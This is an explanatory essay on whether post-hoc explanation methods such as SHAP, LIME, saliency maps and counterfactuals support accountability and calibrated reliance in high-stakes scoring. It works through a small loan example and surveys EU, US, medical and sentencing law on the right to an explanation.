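# Whether post-hoc explanations can support accountability and risk calibration in high-stakes AI decisions

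## What post-hoc explanations are and what they are asked to do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has run, without changing the model. The model is typically a statistical or machine-learning model that turns facts about a person into a score, such as a patient's risk of dying, a borrower's chance of repaying a loan, or a defendant's chance of rearrest. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Hospitals, lenders and courts still use them, and the people who act on the scores or are affected by them want to know how a particular score was produced. Since the 2010s, researchers in explainable AI have built dozens of methods to explain such scores, usually as a list of inputs with a number beside each.

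People want such a list for two broad purposes. A rejected borrower, or a court hearing her complaint, wants to find out whether the lender treated her unfairly and to hold it to account. A doctor reading a risk estimate wants to know how much weight to give it. Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations serve either purpose, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

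### Black-box models and interpretable models

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the function may be too complicated for people to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary and uses more than 130 factors. The reason matters to anyone seeking an account of a decision, because a judge could in principle order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosing a model's millions of parameters would not make them understandable.

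An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its decision logic directly. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. Rudin offers no single definition for all fields, but says such a model usually obeys some constraint on its form. It may use very few inputs, since people can handle only about seven items at once, or be built so that the predicted risk never falls as a certain input rises.

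Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of "readable". A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts all three senses and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect each one whole. Lipton also warned against judging a model's readability by its model family, because a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

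A post-hoc method supplies a stand-in for a model that nobody can read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model", meaning any interpretable approximation of the original. Lipton remarks that people explain themselves in a comparable way. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan without revealing anything about how their brain reached the decision.

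A post-hoc explanation approximates a model, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes that model. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the model is right about the world, so an accurate description of a bad credit model's formula is still a faithful explanation.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, note that many writers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish them. They treat interpretability as a property of a model and explanation as a broad family that includes rules, similar cases, counterfactuals and feature attribution. Feature attribution is the narrower task of dividing a single prediction into one number per input.

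### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns a single decision and global if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. A borrower asking about her own application needs a local explanation. An auditor checking a lender's practice needs a global one, to see which inputs drive the scores across thousands of applicants.

Local and global explanations cannot simply replace each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an input can be important across the whole population but unimportant in a given case, or the reverse. They connect this distinction to a user's choices about whether to act on a particular prediction and whether to deploy the model at all. For deployment, they propose showing the user a small set of explained cases chosen to represent the model's range. Another approach is to compute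 a local attribution for every case and pool the results, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) presents as a way to understand globally which inputs matter.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Bovens's 2007 article on European Union governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than openness or good conduct, and one can check whether an actual arrangement meets it.

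The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally approves or condemns the conduct. The consequences range from a fine to a spoiled reputation. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since for Bovens that possibility separates accountability from the non-committal provision of information. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it.

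When a decision rests on a model, the actor who must justify it is the bank, the hospital, the public official or the company that built the model, not the model itself. The actor can give the forum a post-hoc explanation as evidence of how a score came about, but people still have to supply the justification. For example, an attribution may show that a borrower's debt lowered her score, but the lender has to justify giving debt so much weight.

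An explanation of the model also does not settle which actor should answer for a decision. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct because many people handle a policy before it takes effect. Similarly, a decision based on a credit score may involve one firm that supplies the data, another that supplies the model, a manager who chooses the cutoff, and a clerk who sends the letter.

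Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that each judges the same conduct by its own criteria. Four kinds of people and bodies matter most when a model scores a person.

The affected person is the patient, borrower or defendant. Dhar and colleagues, who sort the audiences for explanations by what they know and what they want, rate this group low on knowledge of both the domain and the technology. Affected people can ask questions but can seldom impose consequences, so they usually need the backing of a regulator or court for the relation to count as accountability in Bovens's sense. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that explanations should help this person to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better result in future. Contestability is the ability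 to obtain grounds for overturning a decision, and recourse is the ability to change one's situation so that a later decision is favourable. A borrower who learns that she would get the loan if she cleared her debts may have recourse even if the refusal was correct.

Professional users, such as doctors and loan officers, typically know their domain well but know little about the technology. They are both a forum and an actor in accountability relations. A doctor acts as a forum for the model's supplier and can question the tool or stop using it. The doctor is also an actor accountable to the patient, and may have to answer to a disciplinary tribunal, which in cases of medical error examines whether the individual physician met professional standards.

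Regulators and auditors look at conduct across many cases, for example to check whether a model relies on a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait such as sex or race. A court applies detailed legal standards to the dispute before it, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type. Statute partly determines how much an actor must explain to each of these forums.

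### Two meanings of risk calibration

Risk calibration can refer to a model's predicted risks or to how people use them. Probability calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so the event should occur in about one in five of the cases that a model gives a 20 percent risk. Appropriate reliance means that users accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

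Probability calibration differs from discrimination, the more familiar kind of accuracy, which is how well a model ranks people by risk. A model discriminates well if it gives higher risks to people who go on to have the event than to people who do not, and it can do that even when every risk it gives is too high. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which an outside study tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with QRISK2-2011 scoring 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2-2011 would select.

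Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The first requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate of events. The second also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate. The third is the usual definition, in which 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent have the event. Checking it takes a fair amount of data, and one suggested minimum is 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The fourth, which they call utopian, requires the predicted risk to match the actual event rate for every possible combination of inputs.

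Checking any of the attainable levels of calibration requires only predictions and outcomes, not an explanation. A model can also come with explanations and still be badly calibrated. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a 2026 study of thyroid cancer, reports that its model underestimated risk in the internal test, with a mean predicted risk of 0.073 and an observed rate of 0.156. At a different site, the model overestimated risk, with a mean prediction of 0.241 and an observed rate of 0.148. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, systematic appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

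*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person observably does with its advice. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A user who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends will get good results, but the paper classes this as compliance rather than appropriate reliance because the user is not telling good advice from bad.

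A well-calibrated model does not guarantee appropriate reliance, since a doctor may still follow it when other evidence plainly points the other way. A probability must also be turned into advice before someone can rightly accept or reject it. A repayment risk of 0.30 is neither right nor wrong about one person, who will either repay or not. The lender turns it into advice by setting a cutoff for "approve" or "refuse".

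### A refused loan, and its SHAP values

The main methods are easiest to follow on a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debt, each of which is either high or low, and the model gives these approval scores:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Low income | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Half of all applicants have a high income and half have high debt, and the two inputs are independent, so each of the four combinations of income and debt covers a quarter of the applicants. The mean score is 0.65, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The applicant has a low income and high debt and scores 0.30, so the lender refuses the application.

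Anyone can read the table for a model of this size, so the model needs no post-hoc explanation, and readers can check any explanation of it. The table also shows a difficulty for attribution methods, which is that the inputs interact. High debt lowers the model's output by 0.30 for a high-income applicant, from 0.90 to 0.60, but by 0.50 for a low-income applicant, from 0.80 to 0.30. We therefore can't say how much debt contributed to this refusal without first adopting a convention for dividing the joint effect between debt and income.

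SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among the players who produced it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the mean. With nothing known about the applicant, the expected score is the mean, 0.65. SHAP then reveals the inputs one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected score.

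Write v(S) for the expected score when one knows only the inputs in the set S. If one knows only that income is low, debt could be either, and the expected score is the average of 0.80 and 0.30, which is 0.55. If one knows only that debt is high, it is the average of 0.60 and 0.30, which is 0.45. Knowing both gives 0.30. The size of each step depends on which input comes first:

| Order of revealing | Change from income | Change from debt |
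|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.125 | −0.225 |

The two SHAP values add up to −0.35, which is exactly 0.30 minus 0.65. The general formula does the same averaging for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

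F is the set of all inputs, and S is each set of inputs that excludes input i in turn. The bracket is the change in the expected score when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so the value for income is ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × (−0.15) = −0.125.

Lundberg and Lee justify this convention with a uniqueness result. They require an attribution to add up to the model's output (local accuracy) and to give zero to inputs that are missing from the case (missingness). They also require that an input's share never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are (consistency). Once the meaning of an absent input is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions.

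Researchers define v(S) in different ways. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output among cases that share the known values. A widely used alternative fills in the unknown inputs from the population at large, whatever the known values are. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) adopts this alternative for its proofs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, as they are in the loan example. The number of sets S doubles with every added input, so software for larger models estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

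The value of −0.225 means that learning this applicant has high debt lowered the expected score by 0.225, averaged over the two orders and starting from the population mean of 0.65. The table of scores shows that clearing the debt would raise her score by 0.50, not 0.225. The value also depends on the starting point. If the starting point is instead an applicant with high income and low debt, who scores 0.90, the same procedure gives −0.20 for income and −0.40 for debt.

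Running the calculation for all four kinds of applicant shows how local attributions turn into a global picture:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP, income | SHAP, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0.90 | +0.075 | +0.175 |
| High income, high debt | 0.60 | +0.125 | −0.175 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.80 | −0.075 | +0.225 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.30 | −0.125 | −0.225 |

Averaging the absolute values in each column gives 0.10 for income and 0.20 for debt, so across the lender's applicants, debt moves the score twice as much as income on average. In the refused application the ratio is a little smaller, 0.225 to 0.125.

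### LIME

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near one case. It first describes the case by features that a person can understand and that are either present or absent, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image. It then makes many variants of the case by removing some of those features, runs the black box on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Finally it fits a linear formula to the black box's outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the following sum as small as possible:

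$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2$$

Here f is the black box, g is the linear formula, z runs over the variants, and π(z) is the weight, which shrinks with distance from the case. A cap on the number of features keeps the formula short enough to read. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

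The loan model allows only four variants, so there is no need to sample. Suppose that each change to the applicant's details halves the weight: the applicant herself counts 1, the two variants with one change count ½ each, and the variant with both changes counts ¼. The best-fitting formula is then

score ≈ 0.989 − 0.233 (if income is low) − 0.433 (if debt is high).

The linear formula gives this applicant a score of 0.322, while the true score is 0.30. The two differ slightly because a linear formula cannot represent the interaction between income and debt. The coefficient of −0.433 means that, in the linear formula fitted around this applicant, the score is 0.433 lower with high debt than with low debt. It measures the difference between two levels of debt, whereas the SHAP value measures a departure from the average, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same input without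 either being wrong. LIME's coefficients also depend on how it weights variants by their nearness to the applicant. If all four variants had equal weight, the coefficients would be −0.20 and −0.40.

Ribeiro and colleagues promise only local fidelity, meaning that the formula agrees with the model near the case. They note that even this can fail if the model is highly non-linear close to the case. One can use the same variants to estimate how well the formula fits and show the user that estimate.

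LIME fits a linear model using weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee found that with one particular set of weights, this kind of fit returns the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, is based on this result.

### Saliency maps

An image has many thousands of pixels, too many for a list of inputs to be useful, so attribution methods display their numbers as a picture. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took the score for one class, such as "dog", and calculated its gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. A colour image has three values per pixel, so they kept the largest of the three magnitudes, ignoring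 sign. This takes a single backward pass through the network.

The same arithmetic works on the loan, assuming that income and debt can take values between low and high and that the score changes proportionally between the four corners of the table. At the refused applicant's values, the score rises by 0.30 per full step of income and falls by 0.50 per full step of debt. A saliency map would show these as brightnesses of 0.30 and 0.50, but it would not show that income raises the score and debt lowers it.

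Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular successor, uses one of the network's later layers, where each channel responds to some larger visual pattern. It calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the image to get one importance weight per channel (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, keeps only the positive values, and enlarges the resulting coarse heatmap to the size of the image.

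A bright pixel in a gradient map means that a small change to that pixel would alter the class score more than the same change to a dimmer one. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects, expecting the bright pixels to fall on the object in the picture, but this expectation is an additional assumption that does not follow from the gradient itself.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, without assigning each input a share of the result. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant was refused because her income was £30,000, and she would have received an offer if it had been £45,000. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything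 else had stayed the same.

The refused applicant has two short counterfactuals. She would have scored 0.60 with a high income and the same debt, and 0.80 with low debt and the same income. Both scores clear the 0.50 cutoff, so either change alone would have reversed the refusal. Changing both inputs would also work, but Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the desired outcome, the "closest possible world". Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance, and these two tie if each input counts the same. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the nearest one alone, since some circumstances are easier to change than others.

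Approved applicants would get counterfactuals too. An applicant with a high income and high debt, who scores 0.60, would have been rejected with a low income. The applicant who scores 0.90 would have been rejected only if both income and debt had been worse.

Software does not always find the nearest change. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with a different outcome, from weak ones, which are any cases with a different outcome. Only a strong counterfactual lets the recipient infer that no smaller change would have been enough.

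A counterfactual describes how the model would respond to different inputs. Wachter and colleagues stress that one can state it without knowing how income and debt causally affect each other or anything else. It does not imply that the applicant can raise her income, that doing so would leave her debt unchanged, or that she would then be more likely to repay. It also applies only to the model the lender used. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity, and under another of those models this applicant might need a different change, or none.

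## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

A refused borrower's right to an explanation depends on where she lives and how the lender reached its decision. In the European Union, she can ask how an automated process used her data to produce her score. In the United States, the lender must give her specific reasons, whether or not it used a model. Patients and defendants have weaker rights. None of the statutes requires SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method, and they differ on whether an explanation must accurately describe the model that produced the score.

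### The GDPR and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

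Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. On request, the organisation must disclose that it uses automated decision-making, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, but in neither article. Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments about medical AI, reports the objection that a right found only in a recital cannot be derived from Article 22. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since settled much of the dispute.

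The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a common arrangement in lending, in which a credit agency calculates a score and a bank acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a rejected loan applicant the score and an outline of its method. It kept the weights of the inputs secret and argued that only the bank had taken a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

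The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no information about its logic, and the bank would owe information that it did not have. The judgment addresses part of Bovens's problem of many hands by placing the duty on the firm that knows how the score was calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must fit one of the exceptions even if nobody objects to its automated decisions.

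### A phone contract in Vienna

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. The city council of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided no further information.

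D&B had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, but the operator had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was false.

That court appointed an expert, who recommended far more disclosure. The expert said D&B should reveal which of CK's data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

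The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The model's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.

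People need to understand why a decision went against them before they can express their point of view or contest it under Article 22, so the explanation they are entitled to must help them do both. The judgment does not settle whether explanations help people contest decisions in practice, which is an empirical question.

The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like D&B's, the court in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It would show the refused borrower in the loan example that she would have scored 0.80 with low debt, which she cannot learn from her SHAP value. However, the CJEU only described something a national court could accept and did not rule out other forms of explanation.

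The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful. D&B could not satisfy it by describing an equal weighting if it had produced the operator's profile another way, and the Court held that D&B must explain any difference between the two results. But the judgment does not specify how much approximation, if any, is acceptable. A court would have to decide whether a formula as close as the LIME one in the loan example describes the procedure actually applied, and what to do about a less accurate one.

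CK also has limited means of checking what D&B tells her. The court in Vienna had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it, but the CJEU gave her neither the formula nor other people's scores to do so. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

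This arrangement fits Bovens's account of accountability, in which the affected person often needs a stronger forum. The authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks, including information the person may never see, and can compare an explanation with the model if it has the staff and expertise.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a new right, which took effect on 20 November 2026 and applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also put their own point of view to the lender.

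The directive reaches further than the GDPR because processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. A bank whose loan officers make the final decision may escape Article 22 by showing that they do not draw strongly on the score, but it cannot escape the directive that way. Górski points out that the directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects", so a lender might describe the types of data it uses, the average weight of each input across all customers, or the inputs that mattered in this case. Courts are likely to use the CJEU's reading of the GDPR as a guide because the directive's wording resembles Article 15(1)(h).

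Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, creates a third right. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

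Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, because the decision only has to be taken "on the basis of" the system's output. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a public body could tell a benefits claimant that a risk score led it to open an investigation, and that an official then stopped the payments because of undeclared income. That explanation might be clear, meaningful and true without describing how the model calculated the score.

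The right in Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the directive takes its place for consumer credit. Article 86 therefore matters most outside consumer credit and where a person influences the decision enough that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

Determining when Article 86 applies takes some care, because the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and delayed many duties for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the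 uses that moved to the 2027 date.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 remains unchanged, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that the amendments do not change the dates of obligations they do not specifically address. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could object that Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is postponed, so no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and a court will have to decide whether being listed is enough before the classification rule applies.

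The postponed sections set out duties that developers owe to deployers. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes interpreting its output correctly and staying alert to the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties concern appropriate reliance more than contestability, because they serve the professional user.

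### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons long before machine learning reached consumer credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either send the applicant a statement of reasons or tell her that she can ask for one. The statement must give the principal reasons and be specific, so a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that firms such as FICO, which develops credit scores, comply by providing a list of reasons, generally four at most.

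The duty applies to every refusal, so the applicant does not have to show that a machine made the decision. But it requires less detail than the CJEU does. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant but need not explain how or why they did. It can be enough to cite "too much debt in relation to income" without saying how much less debt would have been acceptable.

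The reasons must still be true. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. Lenders may choose how to identify the principal factors. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

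Both methods assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor. A more complex model has no such points, so a lender might use SHAP values instead. In the loan example, the applicants who only just passed have a high income and high debt.

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's SHAP values | −0.125 | −0.225 |
| Average for all applicants | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 0.125 | 0.225 |
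| Average for applicants who just passed | +0.125 | −0.175 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The main reason is debt if the lender compares her with all applicants, but income if it compares her with those who narrowly passed. The model and the SHAP values are the same in both cases. With only two inputs, the lender would list both, but with fifty inputs and room for four reasons, the two comparisons could produce different lists. The applicant would not know which comparison the lender had used.

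The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to understand, and that ignorance of its own methods is no defence. The CFPB also warned in that circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

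Under Circular 2023-03, a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the sample form that many lenders copy if the real reason is missing from it. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an accurate reason.

A circular explains how the CFPB reads existing law and creates no duty of its own. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain if the CFPB withdrew the circulars. But lenders would lose the clearest official statement that a post-hoc explanation needs checking. In April 2026, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact (neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group) from Regulation B. That change affects how lenders test for discrimination but not their duty to give reasons.

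### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have a different interest in explanation, because they want to know whether a bank understands the risks of its own models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) with the two other main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

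The guidance advises banks to validate a model by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it over time. For the first step, it suggests that using "interpretability measures" or benchmarking the model against others may be more practical for some models than studying their theoretical construction. A bank can therefore use SHAP values in validation or choose a different test.

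SR 26-2 creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences and gives borrowers no rights. Its nearest equivalent to Bovens's forum is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

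SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must work out suitable controls for them under their general risk management. The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning models that score loan applications. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence (SI)" in ordinary business. Both documents concern the relation between a bank and its supervisor, so a refused borrower would still have to rely on Regulation B.

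### Medical AI

Medical rules in the United States and Europe focus mainly on the clinician. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion.

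This makes explanation an optional way to avoid device regulation. A company can still sell a black-box model as a medical device if the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles list a model's intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic as information to communicate.

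In the EU, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will require developers of medical AI to help hospitals interpret its output. Medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply with the high-risk rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Patients have a weaker right to an explanation than borrowers do, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic devices are classed as high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products. A patient could ask the hospital to explain a low priority assigned by emergency triage software, which is on the Annex III list, but would usually have no right to an explanation if an AI device misread their scan.

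The GDPR may not fill the gap, since a doctor normally makes the decision after seeing the model's output. One could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that a hospital makes an automated decision when its doctors draw strongly on a risk score, but that case concerned a credit agency and a separate lender. For another argument, the review of arguments about clinical explainability cites the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires free and informed consent to treatment. Some writers take this to imply that doctor and patient decide together. This supports requiring the doctor to explain the recommended treatment, but it is less clear that the doctor must also explain the calculations of a model that contributed to the recommendation.

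### Risk scores in sentencing

The leading American case on risk scores in court is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge referred to his COMPAS scores, which placed him at high risk of reoffending, and imposed a prison term. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, in part because the developer's trade secrecy kept him from finding out how COMPAS weighed its factors.

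The court rejected the argument because Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the scores, and because the judge had not relied on the scores alone. In Górski's reading, a separate rationale for the decision made up for the lack of an explanation of the system. In Bovens's terms, the judge is the actor and justifies the sentence by giving reasons that a higher court can review.

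The court did restrict the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges about the scores' limits, including the secrecy of the weights and doubts about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

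This reasoning holds only if the judge's independent reasons fully account for the sentence. If the judge would have given a shorter sentence without the high-risk score, they do not, and the defendant has no way to challenge the part that came from the model. Although he can correct an error in his criminal record, he cannot show that the model gives his age too much weight. A post-hoc explanation might help him do so, but producing a reliable one would take access to COMPAS, which the court did not require the company to give.

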